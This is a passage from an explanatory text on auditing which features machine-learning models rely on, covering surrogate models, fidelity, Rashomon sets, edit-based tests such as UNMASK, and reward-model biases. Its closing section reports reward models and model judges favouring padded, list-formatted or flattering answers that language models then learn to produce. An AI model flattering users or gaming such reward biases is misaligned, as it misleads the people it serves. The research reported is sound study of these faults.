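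Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained both on the same data. One of their cases was a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight of them. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the rest. The label-trained proxy gave importance to the unused features too, including race and sex, because they helped predict who was involved in shootings. An auditor who had only the label-trained proxy might have concluded that the score used race as an input, which would have been a false alarm. (The score could still treat racial groups differently through other features, as Tan and colleagues point out.)

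A surrogate also recovered a published formula for deciding whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate, trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, gave these three features weights of 3, 1 and 1 and every other feature a weight of 0.

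These results show that distillation can work, but both scores were probably much easier to imitate than a deep network. The weapon score is a linear formula, and a linear surrogate approximated the Chicago score almost as well as a more flexible readable model did.

A proxy trained on the labels describes the data and the patterns a simple model learns from them. If it gives the hospital tag a large weight, the tag predicts pneumonia in those data, and a network could have learned to use it. That is a good reason to test whether the network relies on the tag, but it isn't evidence of what the network learned.

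### From matching weights to shared features

Suppose permutation importance ranks the tag second among a network's features, and a surrogate also gives the tag its second-largest weight. The argument that the network relies on the tag then has four steps:

1. The surrogate's weights show which features the surrogate uses.
2. The surrogate's outputs match the network's.
3. Models whose outputs match use the same features.
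4. The perturbation scores would have exposed a mistake in the surrogate, so their agreement confirms the result.

The first step is mostly sound for a short formula if the features have comparable units. Recording age in months instead of years, for example, makes its weight twelve times smaller without changing any prediction. A linear model's permutation scores follow its weights even when features are correlated. The second step is usually checked by measuring fidelity, such as the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. The third step is false in general, and the fourth often fails for the same reason.

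### A feature that copies another

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using a feature the original model ignores. In their proof, two features x1 and x2 are always equal, and the label is 1 when they are zero or above. The original model uses only x2, and the surrogate uses only x1. The two models give the same answer on every input that can occur in the data.

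If the tag (s) and the cloudy patch (c) always appear together, distilling a network that copies the tag produces the same surrogate as distilling one that copies the patch, because the fitting program receives exactly the same inputs and targets. A larger sample from the same source or a better fitting method would not distinguish the two networks.

The surrogate's weights therefore depend on the fitting method. A linear surrogate, w_s·s + w_c·c, fits perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, gives each feature a weight of about ½, both for the network that uses only the tag and for the network that ignores it. A decision tree needs only one of the two features and may split on whichever column comes first in the table.

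Perturbation scores can agree with the surrogate when both are wrong. If the network computes max(s, c), where s is the tag, and the surrogate tree happens to use only c, occlusion and conditional permutation also score the tag at zero. All three methods then fail to detect that the network relies on the tag.

The surrogate and observational SHAP can also both falsely indicate that the network relies on the tag. If the network uses only the patch, ridge regression still gives the tag half the weight, and SHAP gives it half the credit. The duplicate feature causes both errors, so the surrogate is not an independent check.

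Only inputs where the two features differ can reveal which one the network uses. Given a radiograph with a tag and clear lungs, the network that copies s outputs 1 and the network that copies c outputs 0. If such mismatches make up 1% of the audit data, a surrogate that uses the wrong feature still has a fidelity of 99% overall, but 0% on the mismatches. An auditor should therefore calculate fidelity separately for inputs where the suspect and legitimate features disagree.

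A better approach is to distil the network on radiographs from a hospital where the tag is unrelated to the disease. If half of the patients there have a tag and half have a patch, independently of each other, the wrong surrogate would match the network on only 50% of images. These radiographs don't need diagnoses, because the surrogate is trained on the network's outputs. If no such hospital exists, the auditor can add tags to some images and remove them from others, but then the changes in the network's output already show whether it relies on the tag, without a surrogate.

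### What an average fidelity can hide

The problem can arise without exact copies, which are uncommon. Lakkaraju and Bastani also show that a surrogate that omits a feature can have high fidelity if the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the omitted one. For example, a person's postcode may predict their race well enough for a surrogate to imitate a model that uses race directly.

They tested the consequences with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime, then produced three sets of readable rules that imitated it. All three had high fidelity on new cases:

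| What participants saw | Race and gender included | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules without race, gender or the chosen criminal-history features | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history only | No | 98.2% | 88% |

Each of the 41 participants, all law students, saw one version, so the percentages come from groups of about ten people. The difference between 10% and 88% is still too large to dismiss. The rules that revealed the use of race and the rules that nearly everyone trusted differed in fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points. An auditor who accepted any surrogate with a fidelity above 95% would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

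A surrogate can also miss a feature because it can't represent how the network uses that feature. Suppose a network computes f = 10·x3 + x1·x2, where all three features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and x1 records the tag. The variance of f is 100 + 1 = 101. The best additive surrogate, a sum with one separate term per feature, is 10·x3. It explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, and gives x1 a weight of zero. Yet switching the tag always changes the network's output by 2, up or down depending on x2.

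Rare features are just as easy to miss. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 0.3% of their film reviews. A surrogate that ignored those names but otherwise matched the classifier would have a fidelity of at least 99.7% across all the reviews, even if the names determined the prediction whenever they appeared.

### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate that matches a network at one hospital may not match it at the next, where reliance on a spurious feature does the most harm. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied a similar problem in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. Rather than train a readable model from scratch, they simplified part of each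 network's internal calculations and left the rest unchanged.

The first networks learned to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a network has to find the opening bracket it must match. The researchers compressed the lists of numbers used in this search to four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training set, the compressed network gave nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed version often gave different answers, so judging the original by the compressed version would underestimate how well it handles new patterns.

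Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the network attend only to the highest-scoring earlier bracket, whereas the original spreads its attention over several. The simplified version also matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so it hid some of the original's failures.

Networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs showed a similar gap. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One version simplified a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. For characters in repeated words, its agreement with the original was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Java programs with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a difference.

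*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes how simplifying a network can distort which features it appears to use. The researchers took a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, and kept only the two directions in which its internal activity varied most. The reduced network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard one. If the easy feature were a hospital tag and the hard one a sign of disease, this simplification would exaggerate the network's reliance on the tag. It could also hide the network's reliance on a spurious feature that was hard to learn.

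### Many equally accurate models

The copied-feature example is an extreme case of a common situation, in which models that rely on different features predict about equally well. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model.

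The ratio for each model in the set is its error after shuffling a feature divided by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. The range from the lowest ratio to the highest is called model class reliance.

For example, let x2 be an exact copy of x1, each with variance 1, and let the label be x1 plus noise with variance 0.5. Every model of the form (1 − w)·x1 + w·x2 makes the same predictions and has a squared error of 0.5. Shuffling x2 adds 2w² to the error, so the ratio of shuffled to original error is 1 + 4w², which rises from 1 to 5 as w goes from 0 to 1. A label-trained proxy is one model from this set and the deep network may behave like another, so equal accuracy is no reason to expect them to use the same features.

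If even the highest ratio in the full range is close to 1, no accurate model of that type depends much on the feature, which a single proxy cannot show. Fisher and colleagues used this idea to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. They could not run COMPAS itself, so they fitted flexible surrogates to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set ε at 10% of the error estimated in training.

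Their reference surrogate had a ratio of 1.09 for race and sex together. Across all the surrogates that fitted about as well, this ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while the ratio for age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race and sex played at most a modest part in the score and mattered less than the other three features.

This conclusion requires that at least one of the good surrogates relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. That is weaker than assuming one particular surrogate is right, but still hard to check. Tan and colleagues also tried to imitate COMPAS scores from Broward County, and their typical error was about two points on a scale of 1 to 10, even with random forests. The errors of their surrogate and their label-trained proxy were slightly correlated (0.10 to 0.13). This would happen if the data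 lacked a feature that COMPAS uses and that helps predict crime, because both models would then tend to be wrong about the same people.

The method is also hard to apply to deep networks. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over a Rashomon set are unstable.

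### Hiding concepts compared with a surrogate

*Hide and Seek* compares surrogates directly with its own form of occlusion, which hides a named concept, such as "smiling", and records the change in a classifier's output. A model trained on images and text finds the 50 images that best match the concept and the part of each image where the concept appears. The method then tries up to seven ways of filling that region, including blur, black and noise, and keeps the one that seems to remove the concept most cleanly.

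The surrogate is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or PCBM. It scores each image for a list of concepts, then uses a linear formula to predict the classifier's output from those scores. The formula's weights serve as the importance scores. The researchers tested three versions, which use different networks to score the concepts.

They compared both methods with a reference score for each concept on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. On CelebA, the rank correlation between Hide and Seek's scores and the reference scores was 0.42 to 0.62 for the three classifiers tested, while no version of PCBM exceeded 0.29. On COCO-Stuff, the correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 for Hide and Seek and at most 0.21 for PCBM.

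These results favour occlusion partly because the researchers used occlusion to make the reference. They blacked out the region containing each concept and measured how far the classifier's output fell. If a classifier reacted to black patches, the reaction could affect both the reference and Hide and Seek's scores. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity might inflate the correlations, and in an appendix they add a test with a planted shortcut.

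For that test, the researchers added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images. They trained classifiers with this share set from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. As the share rises, a classifier can rely more on the block and less on real concepts, so its accuracy on images without blocks should fall. The average size of the importance scores for real concepts should also fall, so accuracy and average size should be positively correlated. The table gives the correlations, with each PCBM's network in brackets.

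| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |

The paper is inconsistent about the details. One sentence mentions four shares, but the set-up and the table's caption give eleven. The reported significance levels fit eleven, since a correlation of 0.85 has a p-value of about 0.001 with eleven points and 0.15 with four. The text also describes a correlation with accuracy on images without blocks, but the caption describes one with the difference in accuracy between images with and without blocks.

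The most striking figure, −0.84, warrants some caution because the researchers attribute it to a jump in the surrogate's weights at 100%, where the classifier's accuracy on images without blocks had collapsed. The other two versions moved in the right direction on CelebA, but all three moved in the wrong direction on COCO-Stuff, so none reliably tracked the classifier's use of real concepts.

A surrogate can give concepts large weights even if the classifier does not rely heavily on them. If two concept scores a and b are almost identical, the formula 100a − 99b gives nearly the same output as a alone, but its weights are much larger. Hide and Seek avoids this problem because it measures changes in the classifier's own output.

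Even so, the test does not show that Hide and Seek would find a spurious feature, because the researchers scored only the real concepts, not the coloured block. An auditor who saw the scores for real concepts fall might suspect that the classifier was using something else, but would not know what. She would also need other classifiers for comparison. The method also cannot test a feature without a location, such as lighting.

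### The case for readable models

Surrogates have advantages over perturbation measures. Hooker and Mentch recommend additive models partly because they avoid extrapolation. An additive model has the form f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …, and its user can plot each term as a curve. Researchers can distil a network into such a model using only the network's outputs on real examples, so they do not need to create unrealistic inputs such as pregnant men or radiographs with grey squares. This protects against false alarms caused by such inputs, but real examples may not include the cases where a spurious feature and its near-copy differ, which are needed to tell the two apart.

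Tan and colleagues add that an auditor who uses a surrogate does not have to decide in advance which features to suspect, because the surrogate covers every recorded feature. The auditor can also work without access to the original model if its past outputs are available. Comparing the surrogate with a proxy trained on recorded outcomes can reveal unexpected differences. For COMPAS, the two proxies treated the number of prior offences similarly, but the surrogate gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the recorded outcomes supported. The researchers list possible causes, such as missing features or too little data, and say that further tests would be needed to distinguish between them.

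Cynthia Rudin, one of Fisher's co-authors, argued in a 2019 article that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. If a hospital uses the readable model itself to make diagnoses, nobody has to infer what a network does from an imitation of it. A doctor who knows what the tag is can see the weight the model gives it and object before any patient is affected.

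The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that using a transparent model often sacrifices little accuracy on tabular data. They compared additive models with random forests at predicting the actual outcomes in four datasets. The additive models were slightly better on three. On the fourth, which covered weapon searches, the random forest had an AUC of 0.87 and the additive model had 0.85.

The proposal is harder to carry out for images and text. A linear formula with a weight for each of a million pixels is unreadable, and it would probably diagnose pneumonia badly. Developers could instead have a network measure named features, such as the size of a cloudy patch, and apply a readable formula to the measurements. But if the network used the hospital tag to estimate the patch's size, the formula would have a large weight on "cloudy patch" and none on the tag.

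## Tests that can confirm reliance

Importance scores rank many features at once and usually perturb them all in the same crude way. An auditor who suspects one feature can run a better experiment, because she can state in advance what should happen if the model relies on it. She needs a realistic edit to that feature, a check that the edit worked and left the rest of the input unchanged, a prediction of how the output will change, including its direction, and a control that shows how much the output changes for other reasons. Adebayo and colleagues ran a simple experiment of this kind for their spurious score. They added a hospital tag to radiographs and counted how many predictions changed to the expected class.

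### Why direction and control matter

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka et al., 2024) tested networks that predict whether code has a security flaw. Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, so a network should not treat names as evidence of a flaw. The researchers replaced the names at random and measured each network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed flaws and false reports. The score of one network, CodeBERT, stayed at 0.61 on one collection of code and fell from 0.36 to 0.32 on another. From this result alone, an auditor might have concluded that the network hardly uses names.

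The researchers then gave flawed code names that were common in sound training code and absent from flawed training code, and did the reverse for sound code. With the five most common names, the F1 scores fell to 0.52 and 0.21. For one function with a memory leak, such a renaming lowered the predicted probability of a flaw from 0.95 to 0.23. Random renaming, which serves as the control, had little effect, so the larger fall must come from what these particular names predicted in the training data.

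A control is even more useful when the edit adds something the model may react to, such as a mask. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) measures how much a question-answering system benefits when the text it receives contains the answer. The main edit masks the answer, and a placebo edit masks other words in the same way. If masking the answer lowers the system's score by 30 points and masking other words lowers it by 5, the effect of the answer is 25 points. An auditor of radiographs could paint over the tag in some copies and over an equally large empty patch in others. Subtracting the second drop in score from the first removes the effect of the paint, if the model reacts to the paint the same way in both places.

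### UNMASK step by step

*UNMASK* combines a search for suspect features with a test of each one. Its main experiment uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The label records whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. People asked to write a contradiction often just add a "not" or a "never", so a network can learn to go by such words. The procedure has five steps:

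1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair. From 5,000 examples it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate ones.
2. A program checks whether each pattern is associated with a label, first on 70% of the examples and then on the rest. The measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The researchers kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.
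3. A screen selects examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the network still predicts the associated label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the label without seeing the original one.
5. A program compares the network's outputs before and after the edit. The pattern counts as exploited if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

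All ten patterns passed the screen on both networks, BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same patterns were confirmed in each of three training runs. The changes in the table are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the patterns confirmed only in BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed in |
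|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (three versions) | Entailment | 3.1–3.5 | 106–188 | −11 to −15 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
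| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row is poor evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it, although the conclusion is true in general. BERT's average change of −7.4 points is about the same as for several patterns that the edits confirmed, but only 27 edited pairs were available for this one. The researchers calculate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. A 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of roughly 17 points to a rise of 2. Detecting such an effect four times out of five at the 1% threshold would take about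 120 pairs. The right verdict for this pattern is "undecided", because the model might use it even though the test did not detect this.

### Whether the edits can be trusted

One reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits by hand, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a second experiment on toxic online comments. The correct label still applied to 94 of them, 45 from MNLI and 49 from the toxic comments, and 98 no longer contained the pattern. Most of the failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and on a more lenient reading all 50 MNLI edits kept their label.

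A few faulty edits could produce most of the falls in the table for contradiction patterns. If one edit in ten turned a real contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect network's probability of "contradiction" should fall by up to 100 points on that pair, and so by up to 10 points on average. But BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits, and RoBERTa's output barely moved for three of these patterns. RoBERTa is the more accurate network, so it should respond at least as strongly to a real change of label. Faulty edits are therefore unlikely to explain BERT's response to those three patterns. Negation affected both networks, so this comparison cannot rule out faulty edits there, and a placebo edit would have helped.

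Edits can also fail by leaving the feature in place. In the paper's example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows" the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The line of code that detects negation includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot", so the edit passes. A network that responds to negation in general would still respond to the edited version, so the measured effect would be too small.

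The same edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, and each of the four is credited with the whole change. The researchers acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that the change is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. Joint removal has an advantage too, since a second pattern can't step in for the one removed. With the online comments, it confirmed all ten patterns for BERT, while a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others confirmed nine. (The largest effect, about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot". Those are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so reliance on them need not be a fault.)

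*VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, analyzes mathematically how imperfect rewrites add error to the measured sensitivity. Rewrites that pass every check may still alter relevant content or introduce extra changes. Using more edits of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error caused by a consistent side effect.

### The null result on film reviews

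The researchers also applied the procedure to SST-2 and IMDB, two collections of film reviews labeled positive or negative. The search found patterns such as the presence of "terrible" or "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and none counted as exploited. The average change was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

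According to the paper, this is the correct outcome, because sentiment words express what the label records. That is a good reason not to call them spurious, but we should still expect BERT to respond to words like "terrible" when it judges sentiment.

The changes are probably small because each edit had to keep the correct label, so a negative review that lost "terrible" still had to be clearly negative. Its remaining clues can support the same prediction, as in the earlier example of a review with both a low rating and an insult. The test can therefore show that BERT does not need a particular word, but not that BERT ignores it. Probabilities near 100% also make effects look small. If removing a word cuts the odds of "negative" from 400 to 1 down to 150 to 1, the probability falls by only 0.4 points.

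Another result in the paper counts against the idea that BERT does not use these words. Erasing the part of its internal activity that encodes sentiment lowered its accuracy on IMDB from 92% to 72%. This erasure removes much more than single words, so it cannot show how much each word matters. A direct test would be to insert "terrible" into otherwise neutral sentences and check whether the output becomes more negative.

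The null result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm everything it tests, but measuring its false-alarm rate would require a trial run with planted features.

### Tests that leave the inputs alone

An auditor can avoid faulty edits by finding real examples in which the suspect feature and the correct label conflict. HANS provides such examples for word overlap. It includes pairs like "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first does not entail the second. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT was right on only 9.5% of the non-entailed pairs of this type, and on more than 97% of the entailed ones. If BERT had only found the conflicting pairs difficult, it should have been right about half the time. Such frequent errors in the predicted direction are strong evidence that it relies on overlap.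 RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the same type of pair but 30.2% when the second sentence was a continuous stretch of the first.

Conflicting examples can be unusual in other ways, so a smaller drop in accuracy is weaker evidence. The third step of *UNMASK* is a test of this kind. The screen flagged all ten patterns on RoBERTa, and the edits confirmed six. The results do not show whether the other four were false alarms from the screen or reliance that the edits missed.

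With accuracy figures for each combination of feature and label, an auditor can also calculate what would happen if the correlation disappeared. Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports the accuracy of a conventionally trained network on each group:

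| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.7% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.3% | 93.6% |

If both kinds of bird are equally common, the network would be right on about 95% of images when background and bird are correlated as in training, and on 82% when they are unrelated. Accuracy is lower on the conflicting background for both kinds of bird, so a general preference for "landbird" cannot explain the pattern. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is harder to interpret, because patients and equipment may differ along with the tag.

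Few datasets label every background. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sort ordinary ImageNet photographs by how strongly a spurious feature is present. To score each photograph, they average the activity of units in an image network that respond to features people have judged spurious for the category, such as water for "otter". They then compare a model's accuracy on the ten photographs at each end of the ranking. Across 357 categories, all 89 models tested were 10 to 30% less accurate when the spurious features were absent.

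The photographs are unaltered, so a mask cannot cause the gap. But an otter on land may also be smaller or in an odd pose, which could contribute to it. With only ten photographs at each end, one photograph also changes a category's accuracy there by ten percentage points. The researchers found that different models had similar gaps in the same categories (an average correlation of 0.69), and they conclude that training data matters more than training method. They may be right, but every model was tested on the same small set of photographs, so a few hard ones would also make the gaps similar.

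In 15.7% of the categories, accuracy was lower when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", the average difference was 54.2%, because the models often classified photographs showing a lot of car body as one of ImageNet's car categories. In the five most extreme categories, 80% of the images with the strongest spurious features contained several objects, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Lower accuracy when the feature is present can therefore indicate a questionable label as well as a fault in the model.

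### Finding the affected examples by blurring

Kumar's own method is meant to find conflicting examples when the spurious feature is unknown. After training, it blurs every training image and flags those whose prediction changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the birds on the unusual background and 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Kumar then retrained the network, giving flagged and unflagged images equal weight within each class. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used.

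Kumar's explanation is that the network memorizes exceptions individually and that memorized answers are fragile. A simpler possibility is that the network relies on backgrounds. Blur destroys the fine detail of a bird but preserves the colour of the background, so such a network would change its answer exactly when the bird and background conflict. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one dataset and one training run.

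An auditor can use the flags to find spurious features the model may rely on. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (37%) had a conflicting background, but the rate in the training set was just 5%. In 20 flagged images, she would see about seven birds on conflicting backgrounds, compared with about one in 20 random training images. She could then test directly whether the model relies on the background.

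### Length and formatting in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, so if the reward model favours long answers or bullet points for their own sake, the language model will learn to produce them.

*UNMASK* also found patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers used to evaluate reward models. In one part, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In another, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer, though refusing is often right. *UNMASK* did not test any reward model on these patterns, so the results don't show whether a model relies on them.

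To test a reward model, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have GPT-4o rewrite an answer so that one attribute changes. GPT-4o also tends to correct spelling and tidy the style, so they have it rewrite the result again to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other:

effect = (score with the attribute) − (score without it), where both texts are rewrites

In one check, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. An opening vowel should not itself affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of 0. As the researchers added more typos, estimates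 from single rewrites became increasingly misleading, while estimates from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions of the rewrite and add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Length may violate the first condition. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the estimated effect of length includes the value of those facts.

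Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias in all five models they tested. They gave each model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded one (477 words). A model unaffected by padding would pick the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. A test that counts only changes in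 one predicted direction, as *UNMASK* does, would miss one of these two faults. An auditor should therefore state a direction for each hypothesis but also report effects in the opposite direction.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in both directions. It adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks whether the first score rises and the second falls. The second test guards against false confirmation, because if rewriting always raised scores, the first test would pass but the second would fail. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model's preferences, 36% passed both tests, and a model trained on the results of such tests reached 48%. Scores that moved up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time, so these rates are less impressive than they look, but they do show that plausible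 explanations often fail.

*DynaCF* (2026) measures how a reward model's preference changes when a rewrite neutralizes formatting, wordiness or tone. If no valid rewrite is available, it sets the sensitivity to zero. That may be convenient for training, but an auditor could easily mistake this zero for evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature, when the feature was never tested.

Whether reliance on length or formatting is a fault depends on what readers want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of models and people on pairs of answers made by double rewriting. Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. Language models used as judges preferred the flattering answer in 75% to 85% of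 cases, while people preferred it about half the time. Each comparison used 100 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the differences for vagueness, jargon and flattery are large.

Correcting a confirmed fault can create another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models usually rely on several correlated spurious features, so suppressing one can make the model rely more on the others. It cites two corrections for length that more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. After a correction like this, developers need to repeat the tests for formatting, tone and flattery as well as length.
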